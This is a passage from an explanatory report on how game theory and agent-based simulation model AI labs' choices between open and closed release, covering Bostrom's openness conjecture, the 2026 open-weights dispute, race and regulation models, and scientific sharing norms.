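# Agent-based modelling of openness in AI development

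## What openness in AI means and what an agent-based model does

An organisation that builds an AI model has to decide how much of it to share. It can sell access and keep everything else private, release the finished model for anyone to download, or also publish the data and code used to build it. Its rivals then face the same decision in changed circumstances. Some may build on what was released, some may publish in turn, and some may keep their own work private and pull ahead. Researchers can study these reactions with an agent-based model, which is a computer simulation of many separate decision-makers who follow rules and interact. They run it to see what overall pattern results. Here the decision-makers are labs, meaning any organisations or countries that develop AI, and the question is how other labs respond when one publishes its model and where those responses lead.

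Researchers have so far worked out parts of an answer separately, mostly using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Much of this work consists of equations solved on paper, and some consists of simulations, or of experiments in which people or language models play the role of AI labs. No published simulation seems to combine all the parts.

### Forms of openness

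The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), described openness as a vector, a list of separate quantities that can each be high or low. A lab can be open about its scientific ideas, its source code, its data, its safety techniques, its capabilities (what its systems can do and what it expects them to do next), and its goals, plans and governance. As an extreme case, Bostrom imagined a lab with always-on webcams and microphones, so that outsiders could listen in on management meetings.

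He did not treat a model's weights as a separate item, though they are central to today's debate. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during a model's training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its data and code are public. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and controls access to the model, usually through a paid online service.

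For the technical items White, Osborne and colleagues (2024), in *The Model Openness Framework*, drew up a finer list. They divided a release into 17 components and sorted these into three classes, each of which includes the one before:

- *Open Model*: the architecture (the design of the network), the final weights, and documents such as a technical report, test results and short descriptions of the model and its data.
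- *Open Tooling*: in addition, the code for training, running and testing the model, and the test data.
- *Open Science*: in addition, the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a full research paper, and weights saved at intermediate stages of training.

An outsider can use and modify a model from an Open Model release but cannot confirm everything its developer claims about it. Reproducing the model from scratch requires an Open Science release.

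White and colleagues also distinguish completeness from openness. Completeness is how many of the components a lab releases. Openness, in their narrower sense, is whether the licence lets people use, change and pass on each component freely. A lab that publishes its weights under a licence that restricts use does not qualify for even their lowest class, so they object to calling many downloadable models "open source" and prefer "open-weight". They count GPT-J, which has a standard open-source licence, as open, and BLOOM, whose licence forbids certain uses, as only "source-available".

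A model of how labs react to one another needs to define openness broadly, as how much of a system or project a lab makes available to outsiders. It also needs to include Bostrom's non-technical items, which the framework does not cover. A lab can publish its weights without disclosing its plans, or announce its capabilities and publish nothing else. A rival can build on published weights, whereas an announcement only gives it a better idea of where it stands, and it may respond to the two quite differently.

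### Bostrom's conjecture

Bostrom's central conjecture is that openness spreads the benefits of AI and lets more people oversee it, but may also tighten the race to build the most advanced systems. He argued for this without a formal model and called his analysis tentative.

Copying software costs almost nothing, so releasing it for free lets more people use it. Openness also makes it less likely that a small group will keep the gains of advanced AI to itself. Finally, it lets outsiders contribute, and they may help more with safety than with performance. Bostrom argues that a team gets plenty of objective feedback about whether its system works but much less about whether it is safe, so wishful thinking distorts its judgment of safety more, and outsiders have more to correct there.

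If every lab has the same algorithms and code, labs differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them stay close to the front. Say the leader finishes a powerful system and needs six more months to build and test ways to control it. It can take that time if it leads by a year, but if it leads by a month, taking that time means losing first place to a less careful rival. A lab in a close race may also be unable to accept a safety measure that slows its system down, even if a lab far ahead could. Having more labs in the race makes both problems worse, because it is more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards, and because more labs find it harder to agree on restraint.

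Bostrom also points out that openness could reduce the pressure to race, because labs that believe they will share in the benefits even if another lab wins have less reason to put speed before safety. Openness can therefore both narrow the gaps between competitors and lower the stakes of losing, and verbal argument alone cannot settle which effect is larger. Openness lowers the stakes only if labs believe that the benefits will be shared. A lab might publish while the dangerous stage is far off and stop when it arrives, which would avoid much of the risk from openness. But if everyone expects the lab to stop, its early openness gives them no assurance that it will share anything later.

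Because of these opposing effects, he judged each form of openness separately. He thought openness about safety techniques was clearly good as long as it does not reveal too much else, and openness about goals and governance was generally welcome. He considered openness about capabilities mixed, because it helps society prepare but, in some models, also intensifies the race. His worry about tighter competition applies mainly to openness about science and source code. The same reasoning extends to weights, which give a rival a working system.

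### The dispute of July 2026

By late 2026, anyone can download models that are only months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026) estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the leading open-weight model in early December, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models, and the leading American open-weight model about six. China dominates open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

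An earlier Chinese model, Kimi K3, set off a public dispute that summer when its performance came close to that of American frontier models. US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, a group of companies including NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), available on Microsoft's website. By 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed it, including Google and OpenAI, which sell mostly closed models. The signatories argue that open weights let firms and universities build on advanced models without training their own, keep prices down through competition, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They reply that attackers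 already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models, and that many independent examiners will find more flaws than a few closed companies can. They also warn that premature restrictions could drive innovation overseas.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the one frontier lab that declined to sign, replied on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He accepted the points about access and customer control and, for at least some uses, the point about competition. He rejected the assumptions that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He gave biology as a counterexample, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence takes years to produce and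 distribute. He asked for three measures instead of a ban: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

Both positions rest on predictions about what other people will do. The signatories expect developers to move abroad if governments restrict them, and outsiders to use their access to find and fix faults. Amodei expects attackers to benefit at least as much. His remarks on distillation imply that rivals learn from closed models too. A simulation in which a lab gives away everything by publishing a model and nothing by withholding it would therefore exaggerate the difference between publishing and withholding.

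The day after his reply, another letter addressed the other half of Bostrom's conjecture. In it, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). They wanted something close to the option that Bostrom argues a tight race removes.

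### Payoffs, equilibrium and the prisoner's dilemma

The parties to this dispute want different things from openness. NVIDIA sells the chips people use to run downloaded models, while Anthropic sells access to models that nobody can download. Game theorists represent such interests as payoffs, which are numbers that represent how good each outcome is for a given agent.

Take two equal labs, each with a new result that it can publish or withhold. Publishing costs the lab 1, because it gives up part of its lead, and brings the other lab progress worth 3. Such a gain, the progress a rival makes from what another lab has made open, is a spillover. The numbers are invented, and they produce this table:

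| | Lab B publishes | Lab B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A publishes** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| **Lab A withholds** | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B publishes, A earns 3 by withholding and 2 by publishing. If B withholds, A earns 0 by withholding and −1 by publishing. A does better by withholding either way, and so does B, so both withhold and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had published. Mutual withholding is the only equilibrium, that is, the only set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Such games are called prisoner's dilemmas, after a story in which two prisoners each do better by betraying the other, but both end up worse off than if neither had. With a cost *c* to the publisher and a spillover *b* to the rival, the dilemma exists whenever *b* > *c* > 0, because withholding always saves *c*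 but each lab would gain *b* − *c* if both published.

Openness need not create this dilemma. Bostrom mentions that labs can benefit privately from publishing, because researchers like to work where they can build a reputation and a visible achievement brings prestige. If those benefits are worth 2 to a lab that publishes, mutual publication yields 4 each, and a lab that publishes alone gets 1. Each lab then does better by publishing, getting 4 instead of 3 if its rival publishes and 1 instead of 0 if its rival withholds.

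The table also leaves out the effects on everyone except the two labs. In most textbook uses of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is the desirable outcome. With AI, mutual publication could suit both labs but harm the public if it leads to the tight race that Bostrom feared. It could also benefit the public in ways that neither lab counts. A modeller therefore has to record the effects on outsiders separately from the payoffs that drive the labs' choices.

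### The parts of an agent-based model

The two labs in the table are identical, choose once and know all the numbers. Agent-based modellers drop such restrictions and let the agents act step by step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) traces the method to work on segregation and cooperation in the 1970s and 1980s. The best-known early example is in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) by the economist Thomas Schelling. He used counters on a board to work out by hand how strongly people must prefer neighbours of their own kind before a mixed town separates.

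The parts of his model recur in nearly every later one, and a simulation of AI labs would need the same parts:

| Part | Schelling's board | A simulation of labs |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 138 residents of two colours | Labs, perhaps also governments and users |
| State (what is true of an agent now) | Colour and current square | Capability, money, what it has published |
| Rules | Stay if at least half the neighbours share your colour; otherwise go to the nearest empty square where they do | When to publish, what to copy, how much care to take |
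| Network (who affects whom) | The eight surrounding squares | Who can see or use whose work |
| Schedule | Discontented residents move one at a time | Who decides first, and how often |
| Repeated random runs | New random starting layouts | New random starts, discoveries and accidents |

Schelling's board had 13 rows and 16 columns, with about a third of the squares empty. No resident required more than half of its neighbours to be its own colour. In the random starting layout, the average share of like neighbours was 53 per cent for one colour and 46 per cent for the other, and 43 residents were discontented. As they moved, some residents who had been content lost like neighbours or gained unlike ones, and had to move too. By the time the moves stopped, the average share of like neighbours had risen to five-sixths for one colour and four-fifths for the other, and the number of residents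 with no neighbour of the other colour had risen from 13 to 54.

He then varied the residents' preferences and the order of moves. When residents needed only about a third of their neighbours to be like them, separation was slight, so the result depends on a fairly narrow range of preferences. The order of moves changed the map but not its general character. He got the figures of five-sixths and four-fifths by working outwards from the centre of the board. When he worked from the upper left corner instead, separation was stronger, and two-thirds of the residents had no unlike neighbour.

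A separated board is a game-theoretic equilibrium because no resident gains by moving alone. A plain chequerboard is also an equilibrium, ignoring the edges, because exactly half of each resident's neighbours are like them and nobody wants to move. Listing the equilibria would turn up both kinds, but would not show which one residents reach. Schelling's residents, starting from a random layout and moving one by one, reached the separated kind. They stayed there because, as he put it, "somebody has to move first and nobody will." Labs that would all accept an open industry could remain closed for the same reason, so an observer could not infer from a closed industry that each lab preferred it.

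Schelling's model demonstrates that a mechanism can produce a pattern, but establishing whether it did requires evidence from outside the model. Schelling did not offer the model as a history of American segregation. He left out organised discrimination and differences in income, and thought both might well matter more. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in notes on *The Schelling Model* (2012), admires the model but denies that it has anything to do with how racial segregation in America came about.

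### What simulation adds, and what it costs

A small extension of the payoff table illustrates what a network and a learning rule can change. Twelve labs form a ring, and each shares its results with both of its neighbours or with neither. As before, sharing lowers a lab's payoff by 1 per neighbour and raises each neighbour's payoff by 3. After each round, every lab copies the choice of whichever lab had the highest payoff among itself and its two neighbours.

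Suppose three adjacent labs share at the start and the other nine withhold. The middle sharer earns 4, and the sharers on either side of it earn 1 each. The two labs next to the group earn 3 each because they receive without giving, and the remaining seven earn 0. Each outer sharer has a sharing neighbour that earns 4 and a withholding neighbour that earns 3, so it keeps sharing. The labs next to the group have no neighbour earning more than they do, so they keep withholding, and the pattern lasts indefinitely. If only two adjacent labs share at the start, each earns 1 and has a withholding neighbour that earns 3. Both switch, and sharing disappears after one round.

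The two-lab table does not show that a group of three survives but a pair does not. The middle lab could earn 6 by withholding, so the surviving pattern is not an equilibrium. It lasts because labs that copy their neighbours never try withholding there. This case is small enough to work out by hand, but one with two hundred unequal labs, an irregular network and chance discoveries would take a computer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main reason for using agent-based models is that agents can differ in beliefs, strategies and connections, all of these can change as they interact, and the combination is often too complex to solve analytically.

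A simulation also shows how a race develops over time, which matters for Bostrom's conjecture. Whether a leader can spend six months on safety work without losing its lead depends on how far ahead it is when the work is needed. A modeller can run a simulated race a thousand times with little openness and a thousand times with much, and count how often the leader is more than six months ahead at that point.

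An agent-based model needs more assumptions, any of which may be producing its result. If the labs in the ring calculated their best choice instead of copying, all of them would withhold at once and the group of three would vanish. A simulation also covers only the values somebody tried, whereas the proof for the two-lab table covers every *b* and *c* that satisfy the inequality. Schelling thought his samples were too small for serious generalisation. Hayes (2013) noted that decades later, after simulating dozens of variants of his model, researchers could still establish little about it with mathematical certainty. For example, they could not establish how the degree of separation depends on individual intolerance.

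Programs can also contain mistakes that nobody notices for years. In 2009 Michael Weisberg and Ryan Muldoon published an influential simulation in which a scientific community gained from having "mavericks", who avoid approaches that others have already tried. In 2015 other researchers reported an error in its code. Later modellers again found that diverse communities do better, but with qualifications. In one version, diverse communities did better only when the research problem was hard.

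## How a lab's choice between open and closed release is modelled

A simulated lab needs a rule for deciding what to release. The most direct source for one is the game in *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026), in which each lab in a race decides only whether to open its model. They solved the game mathematically, without data. Economists have built other economic models in which labs also sell access to their AI models, and some have estimated parts of these from real releases. Both approaches suggest that labs behind the frontier are more willing to open their models, but for different reasons.

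### Positions and payoffs

Mladenovic and colleagues give each lab a position, a number that stands for its scientific progress. Once every lab has chosen, lab *i* stands at

µᵢ = dᵢ + δᵢaᵢ + Σⱼ Δⱼᵢaⱼ

dᵢ is the position the lab reaches through its own work, and aᵢ is 1 if the lab opens its model and 0 if it keeps the model closed. A lab that opens its model gains δᵢ from the wider community, through bug fixes, extensions and a reputation that helps it recruit. The last term is the sum of the spillovers from the other labs, where Δⱼᵢ is what lab *i* gains if lab *j* opens its model.

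The payoff is the lab's position minus that of its best rival:

uᵢ = µᵢ − max µⱼ, taken over all labs *j* other than *i*

A lab that advances by 3 while its best rival also advances by 3 therefore gains nothing. In the earlier two-lab table, publishing carried a direct penalty and each lab cared only about its own progress. Here a lab benefits from opening, and the only drawback is that it may help the best rival more.

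### When opening pays

If lab *i* opens while the other labs' choices stay fixed, its own position rises by δᵢ and its best rival's position rises by G. Opening is worthwhile for lab *i* if δᵢ is larger than G. The labs are in equilibrium when every open lab gains at least G by being open and no closed lab would gain more than G by opening.

G can be hard to calculate because the release may change which rival is best. It always lies between the smallest and the largest spillover that the lab's release would give to any rival. So a lab should open if its community gain exceeds the largest of these spillovers, and stay closed if the gain is less than the smallest. If the gain is between these limits, the choice depends on the positions of all the rivals. Mladenovic and colleagues print the limits with the indices reversed, which makes them the spillovers a lab receives, but their own derivation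 requires the spillovers it gives.

With only two labs, G is the spillover to the other lab. Each lab's best choice then doesn't depend on what the other does, so neither reacts to the other's release. Labs react to each other only when there are at least three of them and one lab's choice changes which lab is the best rival.

Mladenovic and colleagues argue that labs far behind have the most reason to open. The leader learns little from a weak lab's release, while outside contributors and a better reputation may help the weak lab a good deal. This seems plausible, but the conclusion comes from the assumed spillovers, because the test for opening does not include a lab's own position. If a lab fell three points further behind but its gains and spillovers stayed the same, its best choice would not change. A lab in last place that had discovered something the leader badly needed would do better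 to keep it secret.

### An illustration with three labs

The following numbers are invented. Labs A, B and C start at 10, 8 and 5.

| | Position if all stay closed | Own gain from opening | Gives A | Gives B | Gives C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lab A** | 10 | 1 | – | 2 | 3 |
| **Lab B** | 8 | 1 | 1.5 | – | 2 |
| **Lab C** | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | – |

If A opens, it gains 1 and lifts B, its closest rival, by 2, so its lead shrinks from 2 to 1. If B opens, it gains 1 and lifts A by 1.5, so it falls further behind. If C opens, it gains 2 and lifts A by only 0.5, so its deficit shrinks from 5 to 3.5. Each lab's better choice is the same whatever the other two do, so the only equilibrium is for C to open and for A and B to stay closed.

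| Who opens | A | B | C | Total progress | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 8 | 5 | 23 | 2 |
| C only (equilibrium) | 10.5 | 9 | 7 | 26.5 | 1.5 |
| Everybody | 13 | 12 | 12 | 37 | 1 |

As in a prisoner's dilemma, total progress would be much higher if every lab opened, but here the labs could not all agree to do so. Labs B and C would end up closer to the leader than in equilibrium, while lab A would refuse because its lead would fall from 1.5 to 1.

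The table also reproduces Bostrom's conjecture that more openness brings both more progress and a tighter race. Even a release by C, the weakest lab, narrows A's lead over B, because B learns more from it than A does.

Mladenovic and colleagues define social welfare as total progress and state that an equilibrium maximises it when each lab follows, in effect, the opening test above. The illustration is a counterexample, since all three labs follow the test but total progress is 26.5, below the maximum of 37. When a lab opens, total progress rises by the lab's own gain plus the gains it gives the others. This combined increase is 6 for A, 4.5 for B and 3.5 for C. As long as all three increases are positive, total progress is highest when every lab opens. A lab in the race subtracts its best rival's gain, while a planner would add it, so there is no reason to expect them to make the same choice.

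### Yes-or-no choices and degrees of openness

Mladenovic and colleagues prove that when each lab chooses either open or closed release, it is NP-hard to decide whether there is any equilibrium other than every lab staying closed. They consider only equilibria in which labs do not randomise. No known method solves every case without the amount of computation growing very rapidly as labs are added. Checking every combination of choices can be done by hand for three labs, which have eight combinations, but thirty labs have more than a billion.

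The proof translates a standard logic puzzle into a race, so a fast method for finding equilibria would also solve the puzzle. The translation requires negative spillovers, meaning releases that set some other labs back, so the proof doesn't show whether the problem is hard when releases only help. The result makes no practical difference for a handful of frontier labs. For somewhat larger groups, Mladenovic and colleagues show how to write the problem as a mixed-integer program, which combines yes-or-no and continuous variables and can be given to standard solvers. But in a simulation with hundreds of developers, the result is one reason to give agents simple rules instead of assuming that they find an equilibrium.

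In a second version, a lab can choose any degree of openness between 0 and 1, and its community gain and spillovers grow in proportion. An equilibrium without randomising then always exists, because each further step of openness is worth at most as much as the one before. The value of a further step can fall because a rival that benefits faster may overtake the current best rival. Finding an equilibrium still requires solving a mixed-integer program, so this version is easier mainly in that an equilibrium is guaranteed to exist.

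If C's release in the illustration gives B 3.5 instead of 1, the two ways of modelling the choice lead to different results. With a yes-or-no choice, C still opens, because it gains 2 while the level of its best rival rises by 1.5, from 10 (A) to 11.5 (B). With degrees of openness, C does better by stopping at two-thirds, where B catches up with A. Until then, A is the best rival and gains slowly. After that, each step helps B more than it helps C. C trails its best rival by 4 if it stops at two-thirds and by 4.5 if it opens fully.

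Forcing the leader to publish can also make a laggard stop publishing. If a government forced A to open, B would start from 10 instead of 8, and C's full release would lift its best rival from 11 to 13.5. If C could choose only between full release and none, it would now stay closed.

It is unclear what two-thirds openness would mean in practice. Mladenovic and colleagues give open weights as an example of partial opening, but a lab cannot usefully publish two-thirds of its weights. It chooses which components to release, such as those in White and colleagues' framework, and one component may account for most of the spillover. A list of possible releases, each with its own gains, would probably be more realistic than a sliding scale.

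### What changes when labs sell access

The race game has no customers, but *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) models a firm that can earn money from a language model by using it in its own products or by selling access to other companies. The firm competes with a free open model. If it opens its own model, everyone who uses the model helps to improve it, and the firm's products benefit. If it keeps the model closed, it collects fees, but only its own work improves the model, and outsiders who use the free alternative improve that instead. Opening is permanent, but a firm that stays closed can open later.

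Habibi showed that if opening and staying closed are equally valuable to the firm at some level of quality, the firm opens below that level and stays closed above it. The range between the quality of the free alternative and this cutoff is the "open source window". A firm with a small lead over the free alternative can charge only a small fee, so it gives up little by opening, but a large lead lets it charge enough to make staying closed worthwhile. In the race game, by contrast, the size of a lead has no effect of its own.

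Habibi then solved the model numerically, using assumed rather than estimated parameter values, to see how the window varies with the share of compatible applications that the firm owns. The window is widest for firms of intermediate size. A small firm has few products to improve and needs the fees, while a very large one does so much of the development itself that outside help adds little. A firm with a modest lead gains from an efficient open-source community, but one with a large lead would gain if that community were weakened, for example by regulation.

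For evidence, Habibi compared 86 language models on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge scored out of 100. Each additional ten points of lead over the best open model was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance that the developer would open the new model. Models from Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to be open than those of other for-profit developers, other things equal. These are correlations in a fairly small sample from before 2025, but they fit the theoretical model. So does a remark by an interviewee in *From OSS to Open Source AI* (2026), who thought start-ups were unlikely to open their models because "for small companies, the model itself is all they have".

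A lab can also release some models openly and keep others closed. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites Google's Gemma models and OpenAI's gpt-oss, which are open releases from companies that mostly sell closed models. Habibi's cutoff can explain this mix if each model has its own lead over the free alternatives. The race game cannot produce it, because each lab has a single open-or-closed setting. A simulated lab should probably own several models of different ages and decide separately whether to release each one openly.

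### Future rivals and future gains

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, added a rival that enters later. In their two-period game, which they solved analytically, an established developer sets a licence fee and a degree of openness. A second company, the deployer, adapts the model into a product. In the second period, an entrant offers a competing model, and the deployer picks one of the two. Openness makes the developer's model cheaper to adapt in the first period, which increases its use, but the entrant also learns from it.

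What protects the established developer is a "data flywheel". The more people use the product, the more the deployer learns about working with that particular model, and the cheaper further adaptation becomes. If both developers charge the same fee in the second period, the deployer stays when

*k* × (first-period use) ≥ first-period openness

where *k* is the strength of the flywheel. The left side is what the deployer has learned about the old model, and the right side is what the entrant has learned from it.

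Xu and colleagues find that openness falls and then rises again as the flywheel gets stronger. With the values they use for one of their figures, their formulas give the following pattern:

| Flywheel strength *k* | First-period fee | First-period openness (maximum 1.5) | Result in the second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.19 | High | 1.5 | The entrant wins the deployer |
| About 0.19 to 0.24 | High | 0.32 rising to 0.42 | The developer keeps the deployer |
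| Above about 0.24 | Low | 1.14 and rising | The developer keeps the deployer |

In Xu and colleagues' model, a developer with a weak flywheel expects to lose anyway, so it opens fully and earns what it can (Harvest). One with a middling flywheel can win only by holding back what the entrant could learn (Defend). One with a strong flywheel can safely be open and charge low prices (Dominate). They offer OpenAI as an example of Defend and Meta's Llama models as an example of Dominate, but these examples are loose because they did not measure either company's flywheel. The result is still a useful warning that two labs can be equally open for opposite reasons, since a lab may open its models because it has given up on winning or because it feels safe.

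In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) tried to measure how much of the incentive for openness comes from future benefits. They collected data on 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI, from July 2023 to October 2025. They scored each model's openness on six items, such as its licence and the disclosure of training data, and counted how many developers on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face built on it each month.

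More open models attracted more developers, but the effect shrank as quality rose. On a quality scale where the median observation was 0.17 and the best model scored 0.58, the effect reached zero at about 0.43, so for the strongest models more openness was associated with less adoption. The suggested explanation is that strong models are too expensive for most people to run themselves, whatever the licence. A hundred additional developers were associated with an increase of about 0.05 in the quality of the owner's next model, although this estimate is statistically weak. This increase roughly corresponds to δ in the race game, but arrives one generation later.

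Jamison and Yu infer that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs, so owners must expect to gain later. Only Qwen had a clearly positive short-term return. The direction of this result seems more trustworthy than its size, because nobody observes what openness costs a company. Jamison and Yu first assumed a short-term return of 2.5 per developer and chose the costs that best explained how open the models were. They then used those costs to estimate the same return and got 0.03. When they started from other values, the long-term estimate ranged from 0.05 to about 3,400, though a long-term component was still necessary each time. They also acknowledge that their short-term and long-term measures are closely correlated. Since every model in the data is open, the estimates cannot be used to explain why other labs stay closed.

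The lab's planning horizon is an important setting in a simulation, because a lab that compares only the current round's gains from open and closed release may stay closed when a more patient lab would choose open release.

### Rules that reward openness

Governments can change these calculations. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation duties, which raises the question of how open a model must be to qualify. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) represents such a law with two numbers. The threshold θ is the degree of openness, from 0 to 1, at which a model counts as open. The penalty *p* is the cost to a developer whose model falls below that threshold.

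The developer owns a base model and chooses how open to make it. A specialist company then improves the model for a particular use, and the two share the revenue. The improvement costs less if the base model is more open. Opening the model reduces the developer's licence revenue and adds the expense of documenting and releasing it, but it also improves the developer's reputation, lowers its hosting costs and leads the specialist to improve the model more.

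A developer that would otherwise stay closed compares two options. It can remain closed and pay the penalty, or open up exactly as far as the threshold, since going further would cost more and save nothing. It complies if

*p* > (payoff when closed, before the penalty) − (payoff at the threshold)

Raising the penalty therefore affects openness only when it passes this cutoff. Raising the threshold makes a complying developer more open, but only up to the point where compliance costs more than the penalty. Beyond that, the developer closes the model and pays the penalty, so a stricter definition of openness leads to less openness. Qiu and colleagues call this a deadweight loss, because the developer is worse off and nobody gets a more open model. If the penalty and the threshold are both very high, the developer withdraws the model.

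In the worked example, the base model has a performance of 0.1. Without regulation, the developer keeps it almost fully closed, and the developer and the specialist each get a payoff of about 0.048. With an openness threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05, the developer opens the model to 0.6 and the specialist raises its performance to 0.27. The developer's payoff rises to 0.058 and the specialist's to 0.109, so both gain, although only the developer faces the penalty. The two companies bargain over revenue before the developer sets the model's openness, and under the rule they agree on a split that favours the developer much more. With that split, staying closed would give the developer 0.092 before the penalty, so any penalty above roughly 0.035 is enough to make it open the model.

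Qiu and colleagues also give a general formula for the cutoff, but it assumes that the specialist improves the model equally whether it is open or closed. In this case, the formula gives a cutoff of about 0.2, which would mean that the developer stays closed. Anyone who builds the rule into a simulation should compare the two payoffs directly.

Both sides gain only when the base model is weak. The owner of a strong model loses more revenue by opening, so a larger penalty is needed to make it open, and compliance then mostly transfers money from the developer to the specialist. The race game gives a similar result. Suppose an exemption is worth some extra progress to any lab that opens. In the three-lab illustration, B opens only if the exemption is worth more than 0.5, and A only if it is worth more than 1. C also receives the exemption, though it would have opened without it.

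In Xu and colleagues' game, a law requiring full openness reduces total welfare if the developer's flywheel is strong enough, a result they call the "openness trap". Without the law, a developer with a strong flywheel holds its openness just low enough to keep the deployer. Under the law, it can no longer keep the deployer in the second period, so it raises its fee to earn as much as it can in the first. The deployer then invests less in adapting the model at the start.

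### How much depends on the assumptions

Mladenovic and colleagues describe their race as winner-takes-all, but their payoff also rewards a lab for losing by less. In the illustration, C opens because it then loses by 3.5 instead of 5. If only first place counted, C would have no reason to open, because A finishes first in all eight combinations. No lab could affect the result, so every combination would be an equilibrium.

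The opposite change matters just as much. Suppose each lab subtracts only a fraction *w* of its best rival's position, so that it cares partly about its own progress for its own sake:

| Weight *w* on the best rival | Who opens | Total progress |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2/3 | C | 26.5 |
| Between 1/2 and 2/3 | B and C | 31 |
| Below 1/2 | A, B and C | 37 |

The prediction that leaders stay closed depends on *w*, how much they care about being ahead. Market evidence suggests that *w* is below 1 for at least some companies. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that cheap open models compete mainly with the model, which is one layer in a larger bundle of services. A company that earns money from the other layers can lose its lead in models and still do well. A government that sees AI as a contest for military advantage may have a *w* close to 1.

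Openness may also change labs' incentive to race. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. In an illustrative calibration, three racing labs pass through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, whereas a common rule would stretch it to 69. If every lab published its findings at once, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full risk that its own research added, so all would slow to the coordinated pace. Bostrom feared that openness would tighten the race, but in this extreme case openness would end it. Gan adds that real releases fall well short of this ideal because they come late and labs keep some research private. A simulation could test intermediate cases, where labs are close together but one can still pull ahead.

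The race game also assumes that every lab knows all the gains and spillovers. Some choices would stay the same even if a lab's estimates were far off. C would stay open unless its release gave A more than 2, four times the assumed amount. B's choice is more sensitive to error, since B would open if A gained less than 1 instead of 1.5. Even when a lab's average estimate is right, uncertainty about who will benefit can be a reason to withhold a release that might create a new leader. In the earlier case where C's full release gives B 3.5, C opens. Suppose C instead thinks that B will gain either nothing or 7, with equal probability, which still averages 3.5. B then either stays well behind A or passes it and reaches 15. The best rival's expected position rises by 2.75, more than C's own gain of 2, so C stays closed.

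Real labs probably face a lot of this doubt. Habibi found that researchers working on language models increased their activity on the code-sharing site GitHub by 40 to 140 per cent after Meta released the first LLaMA model in February 2023, depending on the method and the period. The range is wide, and other events in the field may have contributed. The figures also do not measure how much of the work helped Meta and how much helped its rivals, which the opening test requires.

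Spillovers may also overlap. Mladenovic and colleagues add them up, so C gets the full benefit of both A's and B's releases even if the two contain much the same ideas. If each lab could use only the more valuable of the two releases it received, total progress with every lab open would be 33.5 instead of 37. C would still open. A's release would raise B's progress by only 1, because B already gains 1 from C's release, and B's release would likewise raise A's progress by only 1. If A or B opened, it would gain exactly as much as its best rival, so neither would have a reason to prefer staying closed, and full openness would also be an equilibrium.

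Adding up the labs' positions is also a questionable measure of welfare, because it counts the same capability three times when all three labs reach it. If the public benefits mainly from the best model available, moving from the equilibrium to full openness gains 2.5 (from 10.5 to 13), whereas the sum rises by 10.5. Users also care about price and choice, which a progress score leaves out. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that the gap between the frontier and the best open-weight model fell from 0.76 to 0.39 standard deviations over the period studied, while the competitive pressure on closed incumbents roughly doubled. It estimates the benefit to developers who use these open-weight models at 18 to 49 per cent of annual paid revenue.

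Accounting for harm can reverse the ranking. In the welfare model of *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which also counts misuse, releasing weights with minimal restrictions was the best policy in only 6.8 per cent of 2,048 parameter settings. Total progress also does not measure how close the race is. In the illustration, full openness adds 10.5 points of progress over the equilibrium but cuts A's lead by a third, and a planner who thought the leader needed its lead for safety work might reject full openness.

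## When competing researchers share or withhold their results

Long before a lab has a model to release, it has findings that it can publish or keep private, such as a cheaper way to train, a dataset that works, or a failed experiment that others need not repeat. Philosophers and economists have studied the same choice among scientists, who compete under a "priority rule" that gives all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Almost all of this work consists of proofs about small games rather than simulations, but a simulated lab could follow the decision rules from these games.

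### A contract to share everything

The priority rule seems to reward secrecy until a discovery is complete, since anything a group reveals earlier may help a rival make it first. Yet the sociologist Robert Merton observed in 1942 that scientists recognise a norm of sharing their findings, which he called the communist norm. *Scientific Sharing, Communism, and the Social Contract* (Strevens, 2017) explains the norm as a contract that self-interested scientists would all be willing to sign.

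In his model, each research group has some probability of making the discovery eventually, if nobody stops it by getting there first. Strevens treats these probabilities as independent. For any two groups there is also a "race-clinching probability", the chance that one of them is first given that both would have succeeded. Group A's overall chance of getting the credit is then

P(A) × [1 − P(B) × C(B)]

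where P(A) and P(B) are the groups' chances of eventual success and C(B) is the chance that B is first when both would succeed.

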